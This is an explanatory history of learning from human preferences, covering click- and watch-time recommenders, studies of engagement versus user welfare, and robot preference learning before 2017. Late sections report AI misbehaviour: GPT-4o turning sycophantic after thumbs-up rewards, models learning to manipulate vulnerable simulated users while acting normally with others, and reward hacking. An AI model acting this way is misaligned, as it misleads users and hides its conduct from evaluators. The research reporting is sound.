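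The KL divergence used in the penalty gives a rough idea of how much harder policy training can optimize against a flawed score than a ranker can. Generating 1,000 answers and keeping the highest-scoring one, as a ranker could, gives a KL divergence of at most about 5.9 from the original model. Stiennon and colleagues trained one summarization policy to a divergence of 250. Moderate training against their reward model improved the summaries, but with enough training, higher scores went with summaries that people liked less.

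Website owners still try to exploit search engines by writing pages to rank well, and Joachims worried that someone could distort a learned ranking by clicking on the same links repeatedly. But the ranking SVM itself cannot produce clicks. It uses them as evidence of which page is more relevant, whereas a recommender system trained on engagement is optimized to get them.

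## Recommender systems trained on what users do

Unlike a search engine, a recommender system usually has no query to work from. When someone opens YouTube or turns on the television, the system has to guess what to show them from what they and others have watched, bought or clicked before. Most recommenders, like search engines that learn from clicks, rely on this kind of implicit feedback.

### From viewing records to scores

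*Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a recommender for a digital television service that collected no ratings, only records of which channel each set-top box was tuned to. These records are hard to interpret because a household that never watched a program may dislike it or not know it exists. Hours of viewing don't measure how much people like a program either, because they may watch a favorite film once and a fairly good series every week, or fall asleep with the television on.

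Hu and colleagues therefore turned each record into two numbers. The preference is 1 if the household watched any of the program and 0 if it didn't. The confidence in that preference is

confidence = 1 + α × (number of times watched)

With α at 40, a program that the household watched once from start to finish has a confidence of 41, and one it never watched has a confidence of 1. The model describes each household by a list of numbers x and each program by a list y. These might come to represent how much a household likes comedy and how funny a program is, although nobody labels them. Training minimizes the total of

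confidence × (preference − x · y)²

plus a penalty that keeps the numbers small. An error about the watched program costs 41 times as much as the same error about the unwatched one. The unwatched programs still count, because they are the only evidence of what people don't like.

The researchers trained the model on four weeks of data from about 300,000 boxes. The model then ranked about 17,000 programs for each household. The researchers checked how high it ranked the programs that the household watched the following week, excluding any the household had watched before. A random ranking would place these programs 50% of the way down the list on average.

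| Method | Average position of watched programs |
|---|---|
| Most popular programs first | 16.5% |
| Predict the raw amount of viewing | 13.4% |
| Find programs similar to those already watched | 10.7% |
| Predict watched or not, ignoring confidence | 10.5% |
| Predict watched or not, weighted by confidence | 8.6% |

Treating viewing time as a measure of certainty worked much better than treating it as a measure of liking. But Hu and colleagues acknowledged that their test measured how well a model predicts what people will watch, whereas a recommender is supposed to find things they would otherwise have missed.

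Their model learns from one program at a time. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, a paper they first presented in 2009, trained on pairs instead. Their method, Bayesian personalized ranking, assumes that people prefer everything they have used to everything they haven't. If a shopper bought a kettle and a lamp but not a toaster or a rug, that makes four comparisons, such as kettle over toaster. It makes none between the kettle and the lamp. For a user u who used item i but not item j, the loss is

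−log σ(s_ui − s_uj)

where s_ui is the score of item i for that user. If the kettle scores 1.2 and the toaster −0.5, the model gives the shopper an 85% chance of preferring the kettle, and the loss is 0.17. This is the loss of RankNet and of a reward model, except that each user has their own scores. Rendle and colleagues cited the RankNet paper as related work that learns a single ranking for everyone. They did not cite Bradley and Terry, and derived their formula from Bayesian statistics.

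The method uses a probabilistic model of choice and can score items that a user hasn't tried, but not items that nobody has used. Its comparisons are weaker evidence of preference than the ones Joachims took from clicks, because a shopper may never have seen an item they didn't buy, while people had probably seen the search results they skipped.

### From clicks to watch time

YouTube's recommender originally favored videos that attracted clicks, which rewarded misleading titles and suggestive thumbnails. In March 2012 the company began to favor watch time instead. Daily views fell by about 20% in one day, according to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). In a September 2012 post, YouTube said it now suggested videos that would increase a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on later videos. The company took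 longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and noted that it also meant more revenue for the videos' creators.

Watch time is harder to inflate with a misleading thumbnail than clicks are, but people also spend time on things they later regret. By 2019 YouTube was working on a measure called "quality watch time", though Fortune (2019) reported that the company hadn't settled how it would work. Platforms need a measurable proxy because a goal like keeping users entertained doesn't determine which post to show next, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out.

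*What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) describes how Facebook and the news app Flipboard added human judgment by training classifiers on examples that people had labeled as clickbait, then using them to show less clickbait. These classifiers resemble reward models because they learn from human judgments and then steer another system. But they learn from labels on single items, and each covers only one narrow problem.

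YouTube later tried reinforcement learning. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in which the recommender is the agent, its actions are choices among millions of videos, and its reward comes from clicks and watch time. The recommender is trained to increase total reward over a series of recommendations, including future ones.

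An agent learning a video game can try out each new policy thousands of times. YouTube's recommender had to learn mostly from records of what older recommenders had shown, so the algorithm multiplies the effect of each recorded recommendation by

(new policy's probability of choosing the video) / (older policies' probability of choosing it)

If the new policy would choose a video 4% of the time and the older ones chose it 1% of the time, its reward is multiplied by four. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) builds on this method and applies this correction over several steps.

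Chen and colleagues optimized a neural-network policy against a score, as Christiano and colleagues had done a year earlier, but they used viewers' behavior itself as the reward, without a reward model. They also had no equivalent of the KL penalty. They considered robotics methods that keep each new policy close to the last one, but rejected them because videos and viewers' habits change too quickly.

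### How longer sessions can leave users worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a gap between what people watch and what they want can appear even if a platform cares only about its users' welfare, though critics often blame the gap on advertising. The paper compares the platform to a party host who kindly refills a guest's empty bowl of potato chips when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

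Their model divides a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, which happens after each item with probability 1 − q. Each item also has a probability p of triggering the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The authors call p "moreishness". Every item costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. A session has two stages:

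1. While the reflective self is still interested, the user watches 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each.
2. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, at a cost of W each.

Adding the stages gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self knows roughly how visits turn out, and stays away if the net benefit would be negative. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the platform gradually makes its content more moreish:

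| Moreishness p | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 items | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 items | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 items | 0.2 |
| 0.714 | 7.5 items | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Sessions are longest at the point where the user gets nothing out of them, and beyond that point the user abruptly quits. But better content can also lengthen sessions. If p stays at zero and q rises to 0.833, the average session is again 6 items long, but the net benefit is 3.0 instead of 1.5. A platform that measures only session length can't tell these changes apart.

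Kleinberg and colleagues also consider content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish. Engagement and benefit then rise together at first, but benefit later falls while engagement keeps rising, and users still get no benefit at the point where engagement is highest. Further optimization for engagement can therefore harm users even if some optimization helped them.

This result comes from a model and depends on treating the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. The model also assumes that people forecast their own visits accurately. Someone who underestimates how long they will stay might keep coming back even though the visits leave them worse off.

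### Comparing feeds with what people say they want

Testing the argument on a real platform requires evidence of what users want other than their clicks. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed Twitter users for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants saw all of these tweets in random order and said how each made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

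Among political tweets, 62% of those the algorithm picked expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. For hostility toward the other political side, the figures were 46% and 38%. The algorithm's tweets also made participants feel worse about the other side. Participants didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked, although Twitter's own experiments had shown that its ranking made people spend more time on the site.

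The design controls for whom people follow, which many earlier studies did not, but it covers only one platform in one month, and people may give survey answers that are more respectable than their behavior. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what participants said they wanted, the selected tweets were less angry and hostile, but they may also have leaned more toward views the participants already held.

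In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in late 2024 about 19 broader values, such as tradition and caring for others. They used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts, then calculated how well each user's ranking of the values matched the posts that user was offered, on a scale from −1 to 1.

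Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, at 0.30. The posts that the algorithm promoted from among these matched at −0.15, meaning that it tended to favor values the user ranked low. The figures differed by party and by type of engagement:

| Match with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promotes | −0.23 | −0.04 |
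| Posts the user reposts | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the user likes | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user replies to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People often reply to argue, and X's published code gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats argue with posts they dislike and that the algorithm then shows them more such posts. This is plausible, but they didn't test it experimentally, and the engagement figures come from only 961 actions by 149 people. In a replication, the match for Republicans was slightly positive, at 0.04, and the match for Democrats was again negative.

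These small correlations suggest that which type of engagement a platform uses matters more than whether it uses engagement at all. Reposts and likes matched people's values reasonably well. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025), a study of over 10 million posts on seven platforms, reports that users' posts linking to lower-quality news drew more engagement than the same users' links to better sources.

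Two other studies are useful mainly as warnings about interpretation. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 young adults who wanted high-quality news but often engaged with poor sources. Four people who showed no such gap were excluded, so the interviews can't show how common it is. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) examines six months of records from a news app. Where the records allowed a comparison, only 11.3% of clicks were on articles in that day's recommendations, compared with 9.1% expected by chance. Readers found many articles through headlines, categories or notifications, so not everything people read in an app can be attributed to its recommender.

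Platforms do use some stated preferences. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that many platforms predict users' answers to survey questions about posts and use these predictions in their rankings. The experts also agreed that this can help retain users. But survey answers are much scarcer than clicks, and engagement still dominates the rankings.

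### Do recommenders make people more predictable?

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, went beyond the criticism that recommenders misread what people want. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that an algorithm that maximizes clicks will learn to change people's preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. People with extreme political views may be more predictable, in which case making users more extreme would produce more clicks.

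This could happen only if recommendations can change what people like, the change brings in more clicks later, and training picks up this effect. Using reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over months directly rewards changing people's tastes in this way, while training a recommender to predict only the next click does not.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, used simulations to show how that incentive could work, comparing the effects of different recommenders on the same group of users. In one example, users' tastes can drift between dry journalism and sensationalized news. The team trained a model on records of users' behavior to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change their preferences. In the simulations, reinforcement learning moved users toward preferences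 that were easier to satisfy. Penalizing shifts outside a range the researchers considered safe reduced this effect while keeping much of the engagement.

But the simulated users had changeable tastes by design. The result shows that an algorithm can find and exploit this weakness where it exists, but not how changeable real people's tastes are or whether companies' training methods are good enough to detect that.

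Field evidence on whether feed algorithms change political attitudes is mixed. Andrew Guess and colleagues studied more than 20,000 consenting users on each of Facebook and Instagram for three months around the 2020 US election. They switched a randomly chosen minority to chronological feeds and left the rest on the usual algorithm. The switched users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant effect on their political polarization. Germain Gauthier and colleagues, publishing in *Nature* in 2026, gave about 5,000 users of X either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved some of their political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching it off didn't move them back, partly because people kept following activist accounts they had found through the algorithm. Neither change significantly affected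 hostility between the parties.

The X experiment is good evidence that a feed can change people's opinions and habits within weeks. It doesn't show that the changes made people more predictable, or that the algorithm had learned to cause those changes to increase later engagement. Simply showing people more conservative posts could have the same effect.

Studies of YouTube offer little support for Russell's example of growing extremism. Milli and colleagues note that studies have found viewers often reached extreme videos through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people once believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers down "rabbit holes" to them. In 2024, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared real viewers with programs that started from the same viewing history and then followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the programs watched less partisan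 content than the people did.

Russell correctly identifies an incentive, which is a good reason to be careful with long-horizon training. But his account of what recommenders have already done to people is mostly unproven.

### When safety researchers adopted the example

Recommenders are now a standard example in AI safety of a system optimizing the wrong thing, but the dates and citations suggest that they were not why safety researchers started asking people for judgments instead of relying on what people did. Christiano and colleagues cited robotics and other tasks that lack an obvious reward as the motivation for their 2017 experiment, and did not discuss recommender systems.

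The connection became prominent about two years later. In a 2019 essay for the effective altruism community, Vendrov and Nixon proposed testing alignment methods on recommenders, since these systems have billions of users and face constant attempts at manipulation. The ideas they wanted to try included Paul Christiano's proposal for learning from limited feedback. They initially blamed recommenders for harming relationships and radicalizing people. In 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for specific harms was "quite weak and speculative", but said their main argument didn't depend on it.

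In 2020, Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell called clickbait one of the earliest recognized cases of a misaligned recommender. They suggested borrowing techniques from alignment research, including learning a reward interactively and asking people for considered judgments after the fact. They were cautious about claims of harm and called the evidence that recommenders create "filter bubbles" weak. A 2021 version of the paper added Vendrov and Nixon as co-authors.

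Ideas were therefore moving from alignment research to recommenders. By 2022, researchers from both fields were working together on *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, a paper from CHAI, an AI safety research center at Berkeley. The recommender researcher Craig Boutilier was a coauthor. His earlier work with Paolo Viappiani on choosing questions to ask users about their preferences had influenced the 2017 method through robotics, but that influence had nothing to do with the dangers of engagement.

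### Thumbs-up data and GPT-4o

Chatbots brought the two histories together. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it had become sycophantic, praising bad ideas and endorsing users' doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

In a longer explanation on May 2, OpenAI wrote that the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful individually. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favor agreeable answers. It did not say that the thumbs data alone caused the problem, and said ChatGPT's memory of past conversations might sometimes have made the sycophancy worse.

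OpenAI's tests before the release failed in a way YouTube's engineers would recognize. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model because the other results were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

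Unlike watch time, a thumbs-up is a deliberate signal. It is an absolute rating of a single answer, and only people who bother to click provide one. Like watch time, though, it records how someone felt in the moment. A user may give a thumbs-up to an answer that calls their business plan brilliant before they have tried to carry it out. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends Kleinberg and colleagues' model to chatbots and gives the example of a therapy chatbot that prolongs conversations by validating the user, even if this delays progress. In Shirali's model, farsighted users can steer such a system by refusing to engage with tempting content, but this may require them to plan far ahead. A small button for signaling disinterest makes steering much easier.

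In 2024, five months before the GPT-4o update, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom would reward manipulation. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else, so an average satisfaction score would hardly reveal the manipulation.

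Later studies with real people suggest that the incentive to flatter users will persist. In experiments with more than 1,600 participants, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that people rated sycophantic answers as better and trusted the chatbot more, although those answers left them less willing to repair a conflict with another person. In 2025, researchers at Meta trained a reward model to predict when users would respond to a chatbot's answer with a heart. In live tests, training the chatbot to score higher on this model increased hearts by up to 28%, but the researchers also observed reward hacking and had to balance this reward against others.

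## Robot learning from preferences before 2017

Recommender systems learn from records of what people have watched or clicked. A new robot has no such records, so anyone who wants to train it on human preferences has to ask people for them. Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag, computer scientists at Université Paris-Sud in France, began doing this around 2011. They were working on swarms of many small robots that have to achieve something together.

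### Why swarm robots needed a judge

In *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) compare programming a robot in a swarm to designing an ant's behavior so that the colony gets its work done. The goal is defined for the whole swarm, so it isn't clear what reward each robot should get. Demonstrating the behavior is also hard, because a person can't easily act as a robot with a few infrared sensors and usually doesn't know which individual behavior will produce the right collective one. Simulators are of limited use because the computation they require grows faster than the number of robots, and because real robots of the same model differ slightly from one another.

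A person who watches two attempts can often say which was better. In a 2011 method, a robot demonstrates a policy and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. An algorithm uses the rankings to estimate how good a behavior is, and the robot uses the estimates to discard unpromising policies without showing them to the expert.

The researchers measured how much work this saves. In one test, a simulated robot in a maze reached the goal after showing the expert 39 policies on average, compared with 140 when the expert judged every candidate directly. When two robots had to explore an area together, the saving was about tenfold. These are early measurements of the benefit that a reward model brings to RLHF, although a program played the expert and the exploration test used only two robots, far fewer than a swarm.

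### How APRIL works

A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, tried to reduce the number of questions further by choosing the demonstrations more carefully. Their algorithm works in a loop:

1. The robot carries out a policy and records its sensor readings and motor commands at every moment. A program groups similar records into "sensorimotor states" and adds a new state whenever a record is unlike any before it. The demonstration becomes a list of numbers u, the fraction of time that the robot spent in each state.
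2. The expert says whether this demonstration was better than the best one so far.
3. A ranking SVM, the method that Joachims used to learn from clicks, looks for weights w that give each preferred demonstration a clearly higher utility, w · u, than the one it beat.
4. The program searches for a new policy that would be worth demonstrating, and the loop starts again.

The list u describes what the robot does, not how its policy is built. Each policy is a small neural network, and a tiny change to the network may make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and end up somewhere very different. In 2011 the researchers tried to learn the expert's preferences from the network's parameters instead, but this did not reduce the number of questions the expert had to answer.

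Suppose a robot has three sensorimotor states, which we could call driving in the open, turning near a wall and pushing against a wall. In its first demonstration it spends 50%, 20% and 30% of the time in them, and in its second 70%, 30% and 0%. The expert prefers the second. The ranking SVM then gives the states weights of 1.43, 0.71 and −2.14, so the first demonstration has a utility of 0.21 and the second 1.21. The SVM has learned to penalize pushing against walls from the expert's preference alone.

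The program could simply demonstrate the policy with the highest estimated utility next. But the weights are very uncertain after a few answers, and a state that the robot has never visited has a weight of zero, so the robot would have no reason to try anything new. APRIL instead uses a criterion called expected utility of selection. If u* is the best demonstration so far, the value of showing a candidate u is

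EUS(u) = average of max(w · u, w · u*) over all weights w that fit the expert's answers

Suppose two sets of weights fit the answers equally well, and u* has a utility of 3 under both. Candidate A has a utility of 3.5 under both. Candidate B has a utility of 5 under one set and 1 under the other, which averages 3. But if B's utility turns out to be 1, the expert will reject it and keep u*. B's expected utility of selection is therefore (5 + 3) / 2 = 4, compared with 3.5 for A, so APRIL would show B first.

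Averaging over every possible set of weights would take too long. For each candidate, APRIL therefore fits the ranking SVM twice, once as if the expert had preferred the candidate (giving weights w⁺) and once as if the expert had rejected it (giving w⁻). The candidate's score is

w⁺ · u / F(w⁺) + w⁻ · u* / F(w⁻)

where F is the quantity that the SVM minimizes. F is large when an imagined answer is hard to reconcile with the expert's earlier answers, so dividing by it gives implausible answers less influence.

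APRIL has five of the eight parts of the 2017 method: comparisons, a scoring function that generalizes, a policy optimized against the score, active query selection and feedback gathered while the policy learns. It has no probabilistic model of choice, because a ranking SVM doesn't estimate how likely the expert is to give each answer.

### From simulated experts to a real robot

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on two standard problems and averaged the results over 101 runs. In one, the mountain car problem, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. In the other, a simulated cancer treatment, the policy sets a drug dose each month for a year. A higher dose shrinks the tumor but is more toxic.

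They compared APRIL with inverse reinforcement learning, which started from an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning found the best policy in the second round on the cancer problem and after an average of seven rounds on the car problem. APRIL caught up after about 15 rankings on both. A general-purpose search algorithm that used no model of the expert's preferences did not catch up in the time allowed.

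Fifteen yes-or-no answers are very few, but the experts were again programs that never made mistakes. On the cancer problem, the program chose whichever treatment ended with the lower sum of tumor size and toxicity, a number that a programmer could have used directly as a reward. The policies were also small, with 37 parameters for the car and 397 for the drug. The test shows that the algorithm can recover a simple hidden goal when the answers are consistent, which people's answers may not be.

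They don't, as the team found when it tried APRIL on a robot. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2013) report that they could no longer ignore errors in the expert's answers. They added a model in which the chance of preferring the new demonstration depends on z, its true advantage in utility:

P = 1/2 + z / (2δ), for z between −δ and δ

Beyond those limits the expert is always right. Within them, the expert can make mistakes: with δ at 1 and an advantage of 0.4, the expert makes the correct choice 70% of the time. Because δ isn't known in advance, the algorithm averages over a range of values.

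A person then trained a small wheeled robot called an e-puck to drive up to another robot whose lights were on, a first step towards docking. In each round, the robot acted for 80 time steps, and the person then touched its front sensors if it had done better than its previous best, its back sensors if worse, and its side sensors if neither. In all five runs, the robot had learned to reach the target after five answers. In one run, the person mistakenly preferred a worse demonstration, which set back the robot's learning, but it recovered one round later.

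The task was easy, and the researchers had reduced the camera image to 16 states by hand. Still, the experiment combined a real judge, a probabilistic model of choice and a learned utility on a physical robot four years before the 2017 paper.

### Parts from search engines and recommenders

The origins of the robotics methods are unusually easy to trace. In 2011 the researchers wrote that learning to rank had inspired their method, and they fitted the utility with SVMrank, a software library Joachims had written for ranking.

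The criterion for choosing demonstrations came from recommender research. Paolo Viappiani and Craig Boutilier had studied how a recommender should choose a set of products to show when the user will pick one and the system will learn from the choice. They introduced expected utility of selection and proved that a simple method produces a set close to the best possible one. Akrour and colleagues credit them for the criterion and acknowledge that their own approximation of it loses this guarantee. They took the approximation from the Bayes point machine, an earlier method by Ralf Herbrich, Thore Graepel and Colin Campbell.

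They also cite a design tool by Eric Brochu, Nando de Freitas and Abhijeet Ghosh. It helps people adjust the settings of a computer-generated image by showing them different versions and asking how each compares with the earlier ones. A designer may know which image looks better without being able to say what value a reflectance setting should have. Brochu's tool learned preferences as a function of the settings, so it could search them directly. APRIL needed a separate description of behavior because a robot's behavior depends too erratically on its policy's parameters for that approach to work.

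Later presentations also grouped the robotics work with other interactive learning. A poster for *Programming by Feedback* by Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) lists image rendering, information retrieval and robotics as successive examples of interactive learning. Sebag's *Programmation* (2015) adds Viappiani's queries and a 1996 project to optimize the taste of coffee. Such lists are weaker evidence of a connection than shared software, but they show that the researchers saw themselves as continuing this earlier work.

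Joachims also took up robotics himself. In 2013, Ashesh Jain, Joachims and two colleagues published a method for teaching robot arms household tasks, such as moving a glass of water without passing it over a laptop. The robot ranks several possible movements, and the user picks a better one from the list or corrects a movement by hand. The weights then change by

w ← w + α(φ_preferred − φ_other)

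where φ describes a movement by its features and α is a step size. The feature-based version of Elo's update is the same except that it multiplies the step by how surprising the answer was. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, report that after 20 rounds of feedback, the robot's favorite movements scored between 0.78 and 0.93 on NDCG, where 1 is perfect.

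### Asking about short clips

APRIL's expert has to watch whole demonstrations and remember the best one. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, thought this was too demanding. They proposed showing the expert two short clips for comparison, both starting from the same situation. Clips lasted 10 or 20 time steps on most of their test problems and 300 on a bicycle problem, where that was only a few seconds of riding.

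Their method doesn't learn a reward. It assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip that looks more like what this policy would have done. If d_A and d_B measure how far clips A and B are from the target behavior, the chance that the expert picks A is

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((d_B − d_A) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve and σ is the amount of noise in the expert's judgment. If σ is 1 and clip A is one unit closer to the target, the expert picks it 84% of the time. Each answer makes some policies more plausible and others less so, and the program keeps a sample of plausible policies.

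Apart from its units, this response model is Thurstone's Case V, with closeness to a target as the latent score. But Wilson and colleagues write that they borrowed it from earlier work, and they cite a 2005 paper by Wei Chu and Zoubin Ghahramani on learning preferences with Gaussian processes, a method for fitting curves along with their uncertainty. They do not cite Thurstone. The documented borrowing is therefore from machine learning, and the match with Thurstone is only a resemblance unless a link to him can be traced through Chu and Ghahramani's sources.

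The researchers tried two ways of choosing questions. Query by disagreement draws two plausible policies and runs both from the same starting point. It shows the clips to the expert if they differ enough that the expert would choose correctly 95% of the time, assuming one policy were exactly right. It adapts an older technique called query by committee, in which several classifiers vote on an example and the program requests its label if they disagree. Expected belief change compares many possible questions and picks the one whose answer is expected to most change the estimate of which policies are plausible. It usually did slightly better but took about ten times as much computation.

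Actively selecting questions helped a great deal on some problems and hardly at all on others. For mountain car, 50 questions chosen by expected belief change worked as well as more than 500 random ones, because random policies often produced nearly identical clips. Active selection also helped substantially in balancing a pole on a cart. But 25 random questions were enough for swinging a two-link robot into a handstand, and active selection gave little advantage on the bicycle problem.

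Simulated experts answered all the questions. They knew a good policy and made random errors following the response model that the learner assumed. Real people may err in other ways, such as by preferring a dramatic-looking clip. The results are good evidence that the inference works when its assumptions hold, but weaker evidence that people find clips easier to judge, which was the reason for using clips.

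### Other methods, from action rankings to deep uncertainty about ratings

*Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2011), the other paper that introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, appeared in the same conference volume as the 2011 swarm paper. Its method ranked the actions available in each situation instead of whole behaviors. The longer version, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2012), compares this with an earlier method that tried every action in a simulator and learned from a situation only if one action was clearly the best. With nine actions in the mountain car problem, one action was clearly the best in only 15% of situations, but at least one was clearly better than another in 54%, so learning from pairs wasted much less of the simulation.

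Fürnkranz and colleagues also used the cancer problem to show why one might avoid numeric rewards. An earlier study had trained a treatment policy with a reward of −60 if the patient died, and its results depended heavily on such numbers. Fürnkranz and colleagues required only that survival be better than death, and they did not combine tumor size and toxicity into one number. This left some pairs of treatments incomparable, which a single score can't represent. Their comparisons came from simulations, so nobody had to answer questions. The method learned to rank actions without fitting a reward model.

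In *Programming by Feedback*, the 2014 version of their method, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues again asked users to judge pairs of solutions and allowed for users who were not very competent. Christiano and colleagues said they followed the basic approach of this paper and APRIL, although their 2017 work fitted the utility and optimized the policy differently.

Christian Daniel and colleagues (2014) asked for numeric ratings instead of comparisons. Their robot learned to grasp objects while a Gaussian process learned to predict a person's ratings, and the program used the uncertainty of its predictions to decide when to ask for another rating. Christiano and colleagues used comparisons but described their way of choosing clips as similar, so the influence is on that part of their method. Wirth and colleagues note that ratings contain more information than comparisons but that it isn't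 clear whether people can supply it reliably, a question examiners had been studying with essays.

Most of these methods needed a simulator or a large collection of earlier experience. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, removed that requirement. In each round, their program does the following:

1. It estimates the utility from all the comparisons so far. One version of the estimate uses a logistic curve for part of the probability of each answer.
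2. It improves the policy using this utility, but limits the KL divergence between the new policy and the previous one.
3. It runs the new policy ten times and picks the run with the highest estimated utility.
4. It asks for one comparison between that run and the best one so far.

On the handstand problem, the median policy after 15 rounds took 211 steps to reach the goal, compared with 385 for an earlier method. A program answered the preference queries using a hidden reward. The limit on KL divergence has a different purpose from RLHF's similar KL penalty. It keeps the robot exploring by restricting how far each policy can move from the previous one, and over many rounds the policy can still move any distance from where it started. The researchers concluded that with this limit, random exploration may be enough, without elaborate ways of directing it.

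Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues published a related method for simulated driving in the summer of 2017. Their program asked people to choose between two short drives, which it constructed so that either answer would rule out as many explanations of the person's preferences as possible. The study used a logistic model of choice and real volunteers, but the reward was a weighted sum of features that the researchers had picked, such as the distance to other cars. The paper came out within weeks of Christiano and colleagues' paper, so it is better evidence of several groups converging on the same ideas than of one group taking them from another.

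Before 2017, the logistic curve was rare in this field. Wirth and colleagues list several groups that used the ranking SVM's penalty, but only the 2017 paper as using a logistic likelihood on its own. Robotics researchers knew of the logistic model by 2013, however, when Akrour and colleagues mentioned two usual ways of modeling an expert's errors, normal noise and Luce's choice rule, which for two options is the Bradley–Terry model. They cited Viappiani and Boutilier for Luce's rule.

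### Live trainers and absolute signals

Bradley Knox and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin described TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) in 2009. A person watches an agent and signals approval or disapproval as it acts. The system learns to predict this signal for each action in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. People react a fraction of a second late, so TAMER spreads each signal over the agent's last few actions.

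TAMER learned from live human trainers from the start, while most of the preference methods relied on programs for feedback. People without programming skills could train an agent to play Tetris reasonably well within a few games. The function TAMER learns is a kind of reward model, but it is trained on absolute ratings. Wirth and colleagues point out that one could turn the ratings into comparisons by treating everything the trainer approved of as better than everything the trainer disapproved of. This would discard some information and ignore the fact that nobody had compared the behaviors side by side.

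TAMER also differs from methods that use an ordinary reward because it assumes that a trainer who approves of an action has already considered its consequences, so the agent doesn't need to add up predicted signals over time. According to Wirth and colleagues, studies by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal in 2006, and by Knox and Stone in 2012, found feedback about immediate reward hard to use and feedback about long-term results more useful. These findings support caution about which of the two a person's signal refers to. A comparison between two clips is similarly ambiguous, since a person may prefer the clip that looks better now or the one that seems likely to lead to a better result.

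A trainer who signals in real time also has to watch the agent while it learns. The preference methods could let the agent practice between questions if the learned utility was accurate enough to guide it.

### What remained unsolved

In November 2017, Wirth and colleagues, including Akrour and Fürnkranz, finished revising a 46-page survey of this work. It included the paper by Christiano and colleagues, which had already appeared, as one more preference-based method. The survey's main criticism was that the methods needed either many comparisons or a small set of well-chosen features, which take expert knowledge to define. Typical methods used 5 to 40 comparisons, but mostly on small test problems. Harder tasks could require far more. A chess program by Wirth and Fürnkranz that learned from annotated games needed 2.12 million comparisons for its best results, even with only 15 features.

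Methods that could learn more complicated utilities used kernels, which take a lot of computation on large problems. The survey credits the deep networks of 2017 with overcoming this difficulty but criticizes them for needing at least several hundred comparisons. This objection is reasonable when a robot's owner has to answer every question, but less serious when a company can hire contractors to do it.

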